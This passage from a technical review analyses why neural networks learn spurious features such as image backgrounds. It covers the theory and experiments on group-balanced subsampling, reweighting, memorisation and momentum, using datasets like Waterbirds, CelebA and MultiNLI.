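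- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The spurious weights grow more slowly because the aligned examples now have small loss weights. The large spurious weights also suppress the growth of the core weights.

Their main theorem shows that if such a network trains on data with the spurious feature for roughly as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without it, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as $d$ grows. The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of conflicting examples falls faster than $1/\log d$. Only the analysis of Phase II needs this assumption.

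When the share of aligned examples is constant, the evidence comes from simulations with 100 entries, in which some neurons eventually learned the core feature while others kept the spurious one. More neurons learned the core feature as the share of conflicting examples increased.

An idealised calculation with one neuron gives the speed of this late learning. Once the spurious weight has settled, the core weight grows at the rate

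$$R = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

in units of $\eta$ per step. This is 0.28 at $\alpha=0.95$ and 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.99$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the formula gives zero, as if balanced data prevented the network from learning the core feature. That is an artefact of the idealisation, which sets the size of the output weight equal to the size of the spurious weight. A neuron without a spurious weight would then have no output through which to learn anything else.

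LaBonte and Muthukumar expect group balancing to slow the early learning of the spurious feature, but their theory does not cover exact balance because it requires $\alpha$ to stay a fixed distance above one half. Balance is nevertheless enough in this model, because at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the third entry is one more coin flip and the data are the same as in an earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow, who proved that a network of this type learns XOR.

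### Learning a background that is unrelated to the label

In both Boolean models, the spurious feature is positive as often as it is negative. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, instead study backgrounds that are always positive during training. They find that a ReLU network learns such backgrounds even if they are statistically independent of the label.

Each of their inputs is a weighted sum of many orthogonal feature vectors $m_k$ of length 1:

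$$x = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{core}} y\,z_k m_k + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{background}} z_k m_k.$$

The strengths $z_k$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Changing the label reverses the core features but leaves the background features unchanged. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, half of them positive on average. Each training step uses a fresh batch.

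Training on the core features makes a neuron with a positive output weight active on examples with $y=+1$ and inactive on those with $y=-1$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, a constant fraction of the neurons are active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. A neuron gets no gradient from examples on which it is inactive, so these neurons learn almost exclusively from the class that activates them.

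For background feature $k$, the push on this neuron is proportional to the average of $y\,z_k$ over all examples, with those on which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. Suppose that $z_k$ averages 0.5 in each class, and that the neuron is active on 90% of its own class and 10% of the other, regardless of the background. The average of $y\,z_k$ is then $\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)\times 0.5 = 0.2$. If the neuron were equally active on both classes, the push would be zero. So the neuron gains weight on the background only because the background is present whenever the neuron is learning.

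After training, many neurons have a total background weight of the same order as their total core weight, up to logarithmic factors. The error still becomes small on data like the training data. At test time, however, Zhang and colleagues draw the background strengths from between $-1$ and 0. The background then lowers the neurons' input and can deactivate them, even though the core features have not changed. They prove that the loss on such data stays large.

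This result requires the nonlinearity. In a linear network, every neuron always learns from both classes, so the two classes' contributions to the background weights cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that these weights then stay about as small as they were at initialisation.

They also looked for the effect in deep networks. For each of six pretrained image models, they trained a new network of the same architecture to reproduce the model's internal representation, then tested both on eight datasets with changed image conditions. The copies performed about as well as the originals on ordinary test images, but on the datasets based on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they recovered only about half of the originals' advantage in robustness. Neurons in the copies were active mainly on a few classes, as the theory predicts. However, the originals had learned from much more varied images,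 which could explain part of the gap in robustness.

Zhang and colleagues tested an unrelated background more directly by adding red borders to small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, independently of their labels, and training a residual network on them. Visualisations of what the network's units responded to differed clearly in colour from those for a network trained on the original photographs. This is evidence that the network learned the borders, but it does not measure any loss of accuracy.

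### Whether contamination affects a balanced subset

The result does not carry over directly to a spurious feature of the form $a\,v_s$, with $a=\pm1$. When the four groups are equally large, reversing every sign in an example from the two-feature model, including the label, gives an equally likely example. A ReLU neuron that adds up its responses to all the patches is active on exactly one of the two, so its gradient, averaged over such pairs, is half that of a linear neuron. The gradient's component along $v_s$ is then proportional to the average of $y\,a$, which is zero. This argument needs equal loss weights, so it applies at the start of training.

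Zhang and colleagues' data lack this symmetry because their backgrounds are positive for both labels. Photographs lack it too, since a forest is not the negative of a lake. Suppose that a network receives a vector $u_{\text{water}}$ for a water background and $u_{\text{land}}$ for a land background. Each background is then the sum of a shared part and a part that changes sign:

$$\tfrac12(u_{\text{water}}+u_{\text{land}}) \;+\; \tfrac{a}{2}(u_{\text{water}}-u_{\text{land}}).$$

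The shared part appears in every picture, whatever the label, so it can contaminate the neurons even in a perfectly balanced subset. A network that learned only this part would react equally to water and land, and would not favour either kind of bird on either background. The second part is the symmetric spurious feature.

The part of a neuron's response that is the same for both backgrounds can still influence how the network learns the part that differs. For example, suppose a waterbird neuron's input is $+1$ for a waterbird or $-1$ for a landbird, plus 0.7 for water or 0.3 for land, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The shared response to backgrounds is then 0.5, with 0.2 added for water and subtracted for land. The table gives the fraction of pictures that activate the neuron.

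| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 96% | 38% | 57 points |
| Land | 90% | 24% | 66 points |

With four equal groups and equal loss weights, the neuron's response to each background changes at a rate proportional to the difference in the last column. Both responses grow, but the response to land grows faster, so the neuron's preference for water shrinks. In this calculation, the same happens whenever the shared response is positive. If the shared response is negative, as it is in about half the neurons at random initialization, the preference grows until contamination makes the shared response positive.

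This account fits the experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, in which balanced training left red and blue noise indistinguishable in the last hidden layer. They tested only for what distinguishes the colours, so the network might still have learned what the colours share.

The cubic patch network cannot show contamination, because a background patch of constant sign contributes a gradient proportional to $y$ times the squared alignment, which averages to zero when the classes are equal in size. The theory behind the warm-up therefore leaves out an effect that ReLU networks have.

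How much this matters depends on the test. The Waterbirds test set has the same kinds of water and land backgrounds as the training set, so what those backgrounds have in common is always present, and worst-group accuracy would not reveal that a network depends on it. Testing on images with snow, a desert or a plain studio wall in the background could reveal it. Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns this kind of change, where the background falls outside the range seen in training, and group balance does not protect against it.

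### Features that matter in combination

The background is irrelevant to the kind of bird in a picture, but many features that researchers call spurious in language tasks do affect the correct label, though only in combination with other words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes the two cases by how changing the feature affects the correct label.

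The main example is word overlap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A nurse called the pilot" follows from "A nurse called the pilot from the hotel", and the two share many words. Replacing "pilot" with "teacher" in the shorter sentence lowers the overlap and makes the inference invalid. Overlap is therefore relevant to the label, but it is not sufficient, because "The pilot called a nurse" uses only words from the longer sentence and does not follow from it.

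Balancing a feature removes its overall correlation with the label, but a network may still need to learn the feature to use it in combination with others. In the XOR model, the entry $x_1$ agrees with the label in exactly half the examples, so the four groups formed by $y$ and $x_1$ are already equal. The network must still learn $x_1$ because it needs the product $x_1x_2$. The cubic patch network adds up separate contributions from the patches, so it cannot represent a product of two patches. Its gradient along a balanced feature is zero partly because it cannot use features in combination.

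Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks that they added mostly to sentence pairs of one class. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on the original data and on a balanced subsample. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recover each feature from the model's representation. They measured the probe's accuracy and its compression, which is higher when the feature is easier to extract.

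| Feature | Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Original | 90.5% | 3.5 |
| Word overlap | Balanced | 91.5% | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | Original | 100.0% | 47.6 |
| Exclamation marks | Balanced | 97.7% | 10.2 |

Balancing made the exclamation marks much harder to extract but left word overlap as accessible as before. A small recurrent network trained from scratch showed the same contrast on artificial sequences of ten symbols, where the correlation could be set exactly. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical. In the other, the presence of a particular symbol reversed that label. As the correlation between this symbol and the label fell to zero, the symbol became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second.

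A feature can be extractable from a network's representation without causing mistakes. When Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap from the representation of a model trained on balanced data, accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs with high overlap but no valid inference. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect. Training should therefore teach the network to use a feature that matters in combination with others, rather than ignore it.

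Balancing can help with this too, but for a different reason. It gives the network relatively more practice on rare combinations, such as high overlap without a valid inference. This does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, and tested them on pairs with low overlap. The models did poorly, especially on valid inferences, although overlap had carried no information about the label in training. When the same test used exclamation marks instead of overlap, accuracy hardly changed. Valid inferences with low overlap often require knowledge of the world, which the models had not learned from the high-overlap pairs.

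The conflicting examples also need to include the kinds of constructions the model will be tested on. A RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data scored 93.6% on high-overlap pairs without a valid inference when the pairs came from the same dataset. It scored 56.2% on such pairs from HANS, a separate test set that uses constructions that are rare in the training data, including passives and adverbs such as "probably". A balanced subset of the training data would contain few of these constructions.

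Balance may not be enough for CivilComments, because a classifier may need to notice mentions of identity to judge a comment correctly. For example, an adjective that is harmless in one comment can be demeaning next to the name of a group.

### Starting from a pretrained network

The cancellation lemma assumes small random initial weights, but Deng and colleagues' experiments on photographs and comments begin with pretrained networks. People who fine-tune a pretrained network usually give it a new last layer, so its outputs can still start near zero, with all the loss weights near 1/2. The layers below are the problem because they already respond to both birds and backgrounds, and a single unit may respond to a mixture of the two.

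Suppose that one pretrained unit outputs $0.2y + a$ and another outputs $a$, and that training changes only the last layer, whose weights start at zero. With four equal groups, the first step increases the weight on the mixed unit by $0.1\eta$ and leaves the other weight at zero. After this step, the network outputs $0.1\eta\,(0.2y+a)$, so the spurious margin is five times the core margin and the network misclassifies every conflicting example.

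Balance corrects this later in training. The conflicting examples now have larger loss weights, so training gives the second unit a negative weight, which subtracts the background from the output. In a small-margin approximation, the core margin overtakes the spurious margin after about $17/\eta$ steps, or 170 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. But if the mixed unit were the only one, the spurious margin would settle at 0.39 and the core margin at 0.08, and the conflicting examples would stay misclassified. Balanced data can remove the network's reliance on the background only if the network's units let it separate the background from the bird, or if training can change those units.

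Some evidence suggests that many networks represent core and spurious features separately. *Complexity Matters* retrained the last layer of image networks twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and very few neurons had large weights both times. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data arranges unrelated features so that a linear layer can separate them. If so, starting from a pretrained network would violate the lemma's premise but make balancing the last layer more effective.

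If a pretrained network can already detect backgrounds, a warm-up cannot keep it from learning them and can at most discourage it from using them. The probe results are consistent with this. After balanced training, exclamation marks were still 97.7% recoverable from a pretrained language model, while colour was recoverable only at chance level from the convolutional networks of Schrouff and colleagues. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Joshi and colleagues did not compare networks that started pretrained with networks that started untrained.

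### Attributes that nobody recorded

A balanced subset equalises only the groups that someone has labelled. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that real data may contain many competing core and spurious features, while their model has one of each. One can add a third patch to the two-feature model for a second spurious attribute, with its own strength and aligned share. The second attribute's early growth coefficient has the same form as the first's, and balancing the first attribute does not set it to zero.

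In the synthetic data, the core feature has strength 0.2 and the background has strength 1. Suppose the data also contained an unrecorded feature of strength 0.5. Even after balancing the groups by background, the network would learn the unrecorded feature before the core feature if the unrecorded feature agreed with the label in more than 53.2% of the examples, given equal starting alignments.

Balancing one attribute can also make another more predictive. Suppose the lighting in a set of bird photographs agrees with the label in 50% of the pictures with an aligned background and 90% of those with a conflicting one. If 95% of the backgrounds are aligned, the lighting agrees with the label in 52% of all pictures, but in 70% of the subset balanced by background. The imbalance that drives the growth of the lighting feature, $2\alpha-1$, rises from 0.04 to 0.40. If the 50% and 90% were swapped,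 balancing would instead reduce the agreement from 88% to 70%.

Someone who recorded the lighting could balance both attributes at once, but that would double the number of groups to eight. In a training set like Waterbirds, this would split the 56 waterbirds on land in two, leaving at most 28 pictures in the smallest group.

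## Subsampling compared with reweighting, and the cost of a small subset

Cutting Waterbirds to 224 pictures discards 95% of the training data. Reweighting keeps every picture and multiplies its loss by a weight for its group. This weight is usually inversely proportional to the group's size, so that all four groups count equally. A waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

At the first step, reweighting cancels the spurious gradient just as subsampling does, because every loss weight is close to 1/2 and the four groups count equally. Both methods also pull the spurious margin back towards zero equally strongly, as long as the output in favour of the label takes one value on all aligned examples and another on all conflicting examples. Lemma 3.1 therefore gives no reason to prefer discarding data. Reweighting has a small advantage because it averages the noise over more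 examples.

### How memorisation breaks the cancellation

Subsampling and reweighting begin to differ when the network fits examples through their noise patches. Each noise patch belongs to only one example, so a network that uses it has memorised that example without learning anything that helps with new ones.

In the synthetic data of Deng and colleagues, a balanced subset has roughly 400 examples, and each supplies 1/400 of the gradient at the start. With group weights, each conflicting example still supplies 1/400, but the 9,800 aligned examples together supply half the gradient, so each supplies only 1/19,600. The network can therefore memorise a conflicting example equally fast under both methods, but it memorises an aligned example 49 times more slowly under reweighting.

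A short calculation shows what this does to the spurious feature. Suppose that memorisation adds $m$ to the output in favour of the label on conflicting training examples and nothing on aligned ones. The loss weights on the two sides are equal when $\gamma_c + \gamma_s = \gamma_c - \gamma_s + m$, so the spurious margin settles at

$$\gamma_s = \frac{m}{2}.$$

With $m = 4$ and a core margin of 1, the spurious margin is 2. Every training example then has an output of 3 in favour of its label and a loss weight of 0.05. A new conflicting example has no memorised part, so its output is $1 - 2 = -1$, and the network misclassifies it. In a balanced subset, memorisation adds about the same amount to the outputs of aligned and conflicting examples, and the spurious margin still settles at zero.

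Something similar should happen with photographs, because group-balanced sampling from the full training set shows the network each waterbird on land far more often than each landbird on land.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorisation in ordinary training, without group weights. They trained a linear classifier on data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples and was five times as large as the core feature. The classifier relied on the spurious feature at first. When the inputs contained only these two features, it had to shift to the core feature to fit the conflicting examples, and it then classified new examples of both kinds correctly. When each input also contained its own random noise, the classifier used the noise to fit the conflicting examples and never shifted to the core feature.

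They also proved a version of this result for large datasets and vanishing weight decay. In both cases the classifier fits the training data perfectly, but on new examples it outputs the label $y$ when there is no noise and the spurious attribute $a$ when there is. The second half of the theorem requires the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal and the spurious feature to be large enough that the classifier learns it first.

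Two studies looked for memorisation inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the gap between high training accuracy and low test accuracy on small groups to a small share of the neurons, which memorise those groups' examples. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a search on CelebA for the neurons whose removal flips the prediction for one training picture without changing other predictions. Flipping the prediction required removing fewer neurons for pictures from the smallest group. Removing these neurons also lowered worst-group test accuracy less than removing the ones found for other groups, as one would expect if they mainly stored individual pictures.

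### Why group weights lose their effect in long training

When the network already classifies an example confidently, the loss on that example is close to $e^{-yf}$. Multiplying this loss by 62 has the same effect as lowering the margin $yf$ by $\log 62$, or about 4.1. That matters when typical outputs are around 5 but hardly matters when they are around 500.

For a linear classifier that can fit all the training data, the effect of reweighting vanishes as the number of training steps goes to infinity. Without regularisation, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. Group weights do not change that classifier, but removing examples can. Convergence is very slow because the outputs grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

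*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* uses this limit to explain when a flexible classifier relies on the spurious feature. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights of any classifier that gives every training example an output of at least 1 in favour of its label. Memorising an example requires extra weight, so the limit favours solutions that memorise few examples.

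Suppose the core feature is noisy, with a standard deviation as large as its mean, so that its sign is wrong in 16% of examples. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, a classifier that relies on it would have to memorise about 760 of the 4,795 pictures. One that relies on a perfectly clean background would have to memorise only the 240 pictures whose background conflicts with the label. In the balanced subset, the classifier that relies on the core feature would have less to memorise, about 36 pictures compared with 112 for the one that relies on the background.

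The paper proves a result of this kind for a linear model with many noise features. The worst-group error is at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a reweighted model with no noise features to use for memorising. The proof requires an aligned share above 99.95%, far more extreme than in Waterbirds. It also requires the core feature to be noisy. In Deng and colleagues' data, the core feature always matches the label, so a classifier that uses it has nothing to memorise.

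### Experiments with the two methods

The same 2020 paper compared reweighting and subsampling as networks grew. On CelebA, the narrowest ten-layer image network trained with group weights could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. With subsampling, wider networks did better on the worst group, and a large one reached an error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, close to the narrow reweighted network's 11.3%, although it had trained on only 3.4% of the pictures.

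On Waterbirds, reweighting also got worse as the model grew. The paper trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed network, and the worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% once there were enough to fit every training picture. Stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error.

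A year later, Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods carefully and found a much smaller difference between them. They fine-tuned pretrained networks, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. For reweighting, they sampled small groups more often, which has the same average effect as multiplying the loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

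| Dataset | Subsampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Average | 78.8% | 78.4% |

The differences between subsampling and reweighting are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This is probably in part because choosing the best epoch can stop reweighted training before memorisation does much harm. Idrissi and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with 1,200 noise features, where reweighting also worked, but only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. They recommended trying subsampling first because it trains faster, depends less on regularisation and stays stable in long runs.

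Given these results, the case for subsampling is weaker in a short warm-up than in training to convergence. If the warm-up ends before the network memorises the small groups, reweighting should work about as well as subsampling.

Other methods keep all the data and counteract memorisation directly. Bayat and colleagues adjust the loss on each training example according to the predictions of networks that did not train on it. A memorised example therefore still counts as difficult if those networks misclassify it. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA without group labels for the training data.

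*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) sets a separate weight for each example. It gives high weights to conflicting examples and to aligned pictures whose backgrounds are hard to identify as land or water. Its method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among methods that use group labels only for validation. Good results therefore do not require discarding most of the large groups, although doing so is simple.

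### When discarding data helps in theory

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation for the success of subsampling, one that does not involve memorisation, in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*. They start from the fact that the position of a maximum-margin classifier depends only on the outermost points of each class. They model each of the four groups as a cloud of points. The clouds have the same shape, but their centres are shifted along the core and spurious features.

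If the groups' distributions have tails, as normal distributions do, larger groups tend to contain points further from the mean. The largest of 56 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 3,498 is about 3.6 above. The large aligned groups can then determine the boundary, and the classifier converges to the one it would learn without the conflicting groups, which uses both features. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case.

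If the groups' distributions have a sharp edge, as uniform distributions do, small and large groups extend almost equally far. The classifier then converges to one that uses only the core feature, even on the unbalanced data, so discarding examples doesn't help.

The theorem for clouds with tails requires the large groups to extend further than the small ones by at least twice the spurious shift. With the group sizes above, the difference is 1.3 standard deviations, so the spurious shift can be at most about 0.65 standard deviations. The theorem thus covers spurious features that are weak relative to the spread within a group, whereas Deng and colleagues study strong ones with no spread. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling only with ordinary training, but their conclusion also applies to reweighting in the limit of long training, because group weights do not affect the maximum-margin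 classifier.

They tested the idea on trained networks by reducing the last layer's features to the four directions with the most variation. Retraining a linear classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features had tails, which is consistent with the theory but does not show that the tails caused the gain.

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach a similar conclusion for regression. They prove that subsampling improves predictions for the small group when the model has more random features than training examples. When it has fewer, they prefer reweighting because it makes better use of the data. In their model, inputs have the same distribution in both groups and only the relationship between input and output differs, so no spurious feature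 distinguishes the groups.

### Balanced subsets that work badly

More recent experiments show that equal group counts are not always enough. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained networks on subsets of ten datasets for a fixed number of training steps. With 40% of the data, random sampling spread as evenly as possible across groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than purely random sampling on seven datasets, including Waterbirds, where accuracy rose from 58.2% to 83.3%. Worst-group accuracy fell on the other three, including CivilComments, where it dropped from 77.4% to 72.0%.

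Subsets of this size are often far from balanced. Forty percent of Waterbirds is 1,918 pictures, and at most 240 of them can be conflicting, so at least 87% are still aligned. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about exactly balanced subsets.

In a second experiment, more directly relevant to a warm-up subset, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they took. On Waterbirds and on a version of UrbanCars with a co-occurring object as the spurious feature, the most difficult examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than random ones did. The researchers measured difficulty by how far a trained network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label. This measure also tends to pick out mislabelled and very unusual examples.

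PDE's random choice avoids this problem in the larger groups, but the smallest group enters the subset whole, with any mislabelled or unusual examples.

### How large the subset must be

A small subset also makes memorisation easier, because each example contributes a larger share of the gradient and its noise patch can then compete with the core feature. The growth rules of the two-feature model give an estimate of the minimum subset size.

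Let $N_0$ be the number of examples in the subset, and let $u$ be a neuron's alignment with the noise patch of one example, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. The squared length of the patch is about $\sigma_p^2$. If the noise patches of different examples do not overlap, only that example changes $u$, and early in training

$$\Delta u = \frac{3\eta\,\sigma_p^2}{2N_0}\,u^2.$$

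This has the same form as the growth of the core alignment, so the two takeoff times are

$$t_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{1.5\,\eta\,\beta_c^3\, c_0}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} = \frac{N_0}{1.5\,\eta\,\sigma_p^2\, u_0},$$

where $c_0$ and $u_0$ are the starting alignments. Random initial weights make $u_0$ typically $\sigma_p$ times as large as $c_0$. The core feature therefore takes off first if

$$N_0 > \left(\frac{\sigma_p}{\beta_c}\right)^3.$$

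With $\sigma_p = 0.78$ and $\beta_c = 0.2$, the minimum subset size for the core feature to overtake a typical example's noise is about 59, well below the roughly 400 examples in the subset. Among 400 examples and 40 neurons, some noise alignments start unusually high, and the core feature needs about 110 examples to outgrow the highest of them.

The minimum subset size rises steeply as the core feature gets weaker. Halving the feature's strength to $\beta_c = 0.1$ raises the minimum to 475, so the subset of 400 would be too small. The subset can also fall below the minimum if conflicting examples are rare. With 10,000 training examples, fewer than about 30 conflicting ones would leave a subset smaller than 59, the minimum at the original strength.

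Reweighting does not remove this limit, because each conflicting example has the same influence as in the subset, but the two methods would fail differently. If the subset is too small, the network memorises it and learns neither feature, so it does little better than guessing on new examples. With group weights, the network memorises the conflicting examples and then learns from the aligned ones, which favour the spurious feature if it is the stronger one.

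*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar condition for inputs with one core patch and one noise patch. The network's neurons raise positive responses to a power $q > 2$ and set negative ones to zero. In the notation used here, with $q = 3$, the network learns the core feature without memorising the noise if the number of examples exceeds $(\sigma_p/\beta_c)^3$ by a logarithmic factor. When the condition fails, the network can still fit the training data, but its test loss stays above a constant.

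Both the estimate and the theorem need nearly orthogonal noise patches, which the synthetic data do not have. The inputs have 50 dimensions, so at most 50 vectors can be mutually orthogonal, not 400. Two noise patches typically overlap by 14% of their squared length. Summed over the subset, these overlaps change a typical noise alignment in a random direction, about five times as strongly as the example's own patch does. Their effect would be weaker than that of the example's own patch only in more than about 1,200 dimensions. The theorem of Cao and colleagues requires a far higher dimension, on the order of the fourth power of neurons times examples, which is above $10^{16}$ here.

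The figure of 59 is therefore a rough guide rather than a threshold. In the experiment, the core alignment grew during the warm-up, so the network could learn the core feature from about 400 examples despite the noise.

For photographs, neither $\sigma_p$ nor $\beta_c$ is known. If the formula applied, the 224 pictures in the Waterbirds subset would be enough only for noise up to six times as large as the core feature, and the 5,548 pictures in the CelebA subset only for noise up to almost 18 times as large. Pretraining should relax these limits, because a pretrained network already responds to birds and faces. Deng and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds by training a pretrained network on the 224 pictures alone.

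### How long the warm-up must last

The warm-up has to last roughly until a neuron's alignment with the core feature starts to grow rapidly, which takes $1/(1.5\,\eta\,\beta_c^3 c_0)$ steps from a starting alignment of $c_0$. Halving the core feature's strength makes this eight times longer. Cao and colleagues derive a time for their network to learn the core feature that depends in the same way on the learning rate, the feature's strength and the size of the initial weights.

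For their synthetic data, Deng and colleagues used 800 warm-up steps with a learning rate of 0.03 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9. Their published momentum formula multiplies each new gradient by 0.1, which keeps the effective learning rate at 0.03. Common software leaves out this factor, which raises the effective rate to about 0.3. The table gives the takeoff time for both versions.

| Largest starting core alignment | Steps at effective rate 0.03 | Steps at effective rate 0.3 |
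|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27,800 | 2,780 |
| 0.3 | 9,260 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 5,560 | 560 |

If the initial weights have a variance of $1/d$, which matches their theory up to logarithmic factors, the largest of 40 core alignments starts at about 0.3. At an effective rate of 0.03, 800 steps would increase it by less than a tenth. At an effective rate of 0.3, the same number of steps would increase it about sevenfold, to just short of takeoff.

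Their ERM runs trained faster with momentum, which also suggests the higher rate. The run with momentum used a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.1, so under the published formula it would have been slower than the run without momentum.

The takeoff time does not depend on the size of the subset, and reweighting the full data would take the same number of steps. But a full-batch step on 400 examples needs 1/25 of the computation of a step on 10,000. In a short first stage, discarding data is more certain to save computation than to protect against memorisation.

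A warm-up can also continue for some time after takeoff. By the estimate above, a typical noise alignment in a subset of 400 would need almost seven times as many steps as the core alignment. By then the core feature would have reduced the loss weights, which slows memorisation further.

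## What happens when the remaining data are added

The warm-up leaves most of the training data unused, and nearly all of the remaining examples are aligned. In Waterbirds, 4,571 pictures remain: 3,442 landbirds on land, 1,001 waterbirds on water and 128 landbirds on water. The background agrees with the label in 97% of them. In the synthetic data, roughly 9,600 examples remain, and almost all of them are aligned.

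Deng and colleagues slow the change by trying to draw a similar number of new examples from each group. Only three groups in Waterbirds have pictures left, so a portion of ten contains three or four from each, and the landbirds on water run out after about 38 portions. By then the aligned share has risen from 50% to about 60%, compared with about 80% if the portions had been purely random. Every picture added after the landbirds on water run out is aligned.

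In the synthetic data, with equal starting alignments, the spurious feature grows faster than the core feature once the imbalance $2\alpha - 1$ exceeds the core signal of 0.008. Adding $k$ aligned examples to a balanced set of 400 gives an imbalance of $k/(400+k)$, which is 0.0074 for three examples and 0.0099 for four. Four aligned examples are therefore enough to restore the early condition for learning the spurious feature, and the remaining data contain thousands more.

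Whatever protects the network during the expansion must come from what it learned in the warm-up, which could be stored in the optimiser's record of past gradients or in the network's weights. Deng and colleagues rely mainly on the optimiser's record.

### The momentum argument

Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running average $g$ of past gradients and moves the weights along this average. With a momentum coefficient $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the update is

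$$g^{(t+1)} = \mu\, g^{(t)} + (1-\mu)\,\nabla L(W^{(t)}), \qquad W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)} - \eta\, g^{(t+1)}.$$

During the warm-up, the core feature gives a consistent gradient, so $g$ develops a large component along $v_c$. Deng and colleagues argue that this component keeps the core alignments growing after the remaining data are added, even if the current gradient along $v_c$ is small because the core feature is weak. The core alignments would then grow faster than the spurious ones, as they do in data where the core feature is stronger.

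The argument draws on a theorem by Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*. They study the same kind of cubic network on inputs with one relevant feature and several noise patches. The feature is strong in most examples and weak in a small fraction. Plain gradient descent learns the feature from the strong examples, whose gradients then shrink. The remaining gradient comes from the weak examples and is mostly noise, so the network memorises them and fails on new weak examples. With momentum, the stored gradients keep moving the weights in the feature's direction until the network can also use it to classify the weak examples.

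Jelassi and Li also tested this on small photographs, after shuffling the colour channels in 10% of them to make the usual features harder to use. A network trained with full-batch gradient descent classified 34.8% of the altered test images correctly without momentum and 53.3% with it.

The theorem does not cover spurious features. Momentum averages every component of the gradient in the same way, so a steady push towards the spurious feature (the background) accumulates just as one towards the core feature (the bird) does. Consistent with this, adding momentum to ordinary training on the synthetic data left worst-group accuracy at 0%.

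The stored gradients also fade quickly. Writing out the average gives

$$g^{(t+1)} = (1-\mu)\sum_{k=0}^{t}\mu^k\,\nabla L(W^{(t-k)}),$$

so the weight of a gradient shrinks by the factor $\mu$ at every step. With $\mu = 0.9$, which Deng and colleagues used for the synthetic data, it halves in under seven steps and falls to 0.5% of its initial value after 50. If all new gradients suddenly vanished, the stored ones would move the network only as far as nine more steps of the latest size.

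Jelassi and Li assume a momentum coefficient $\mu$ of $1 - \text{polylog}(d)/d$, where $\text{polylog}(d)$ is some power of $\log d$. The memory then lasts for a number of steps nearly proportional to the dimension $d$. In their proof, the stored gradients increase the feature alignment by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\mu}$, ignoring logarithms. With their coefficient, this factor grows with $d$, but at $\mu = 0.9$ it is only 3.2. A short memory can still help. In their 30-dimensional synthetic data, momentum of 0.9 was enough to classify the weak examples correctly.

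The expansion lasts much longer than this memory. On Waterbirds, ten passes over the subset take about 40 steps, so if the coefficient is also 0.9, the last warm-up gradient has 1.5% of its initial weight when the second portion is added. On CelebA, about 440 steps separate two portions, and almost none of that weight remains. Later gradients can still point towards the core feature, but they come from the network's current weights and data, not from this memory.

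Jelassi and Li also found that momentum does not always improve accuracy on new data. It made almost no difference when they drew the inputs from a normal distribution and labelled them with another neural network. On photographs, data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, removed most of the benefit at small and medium batch sizes. Deng and colleagues used both when they trained on Waterbirds, since their ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, and their batch size was 64.

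### How a learned core feature slows the spurious one

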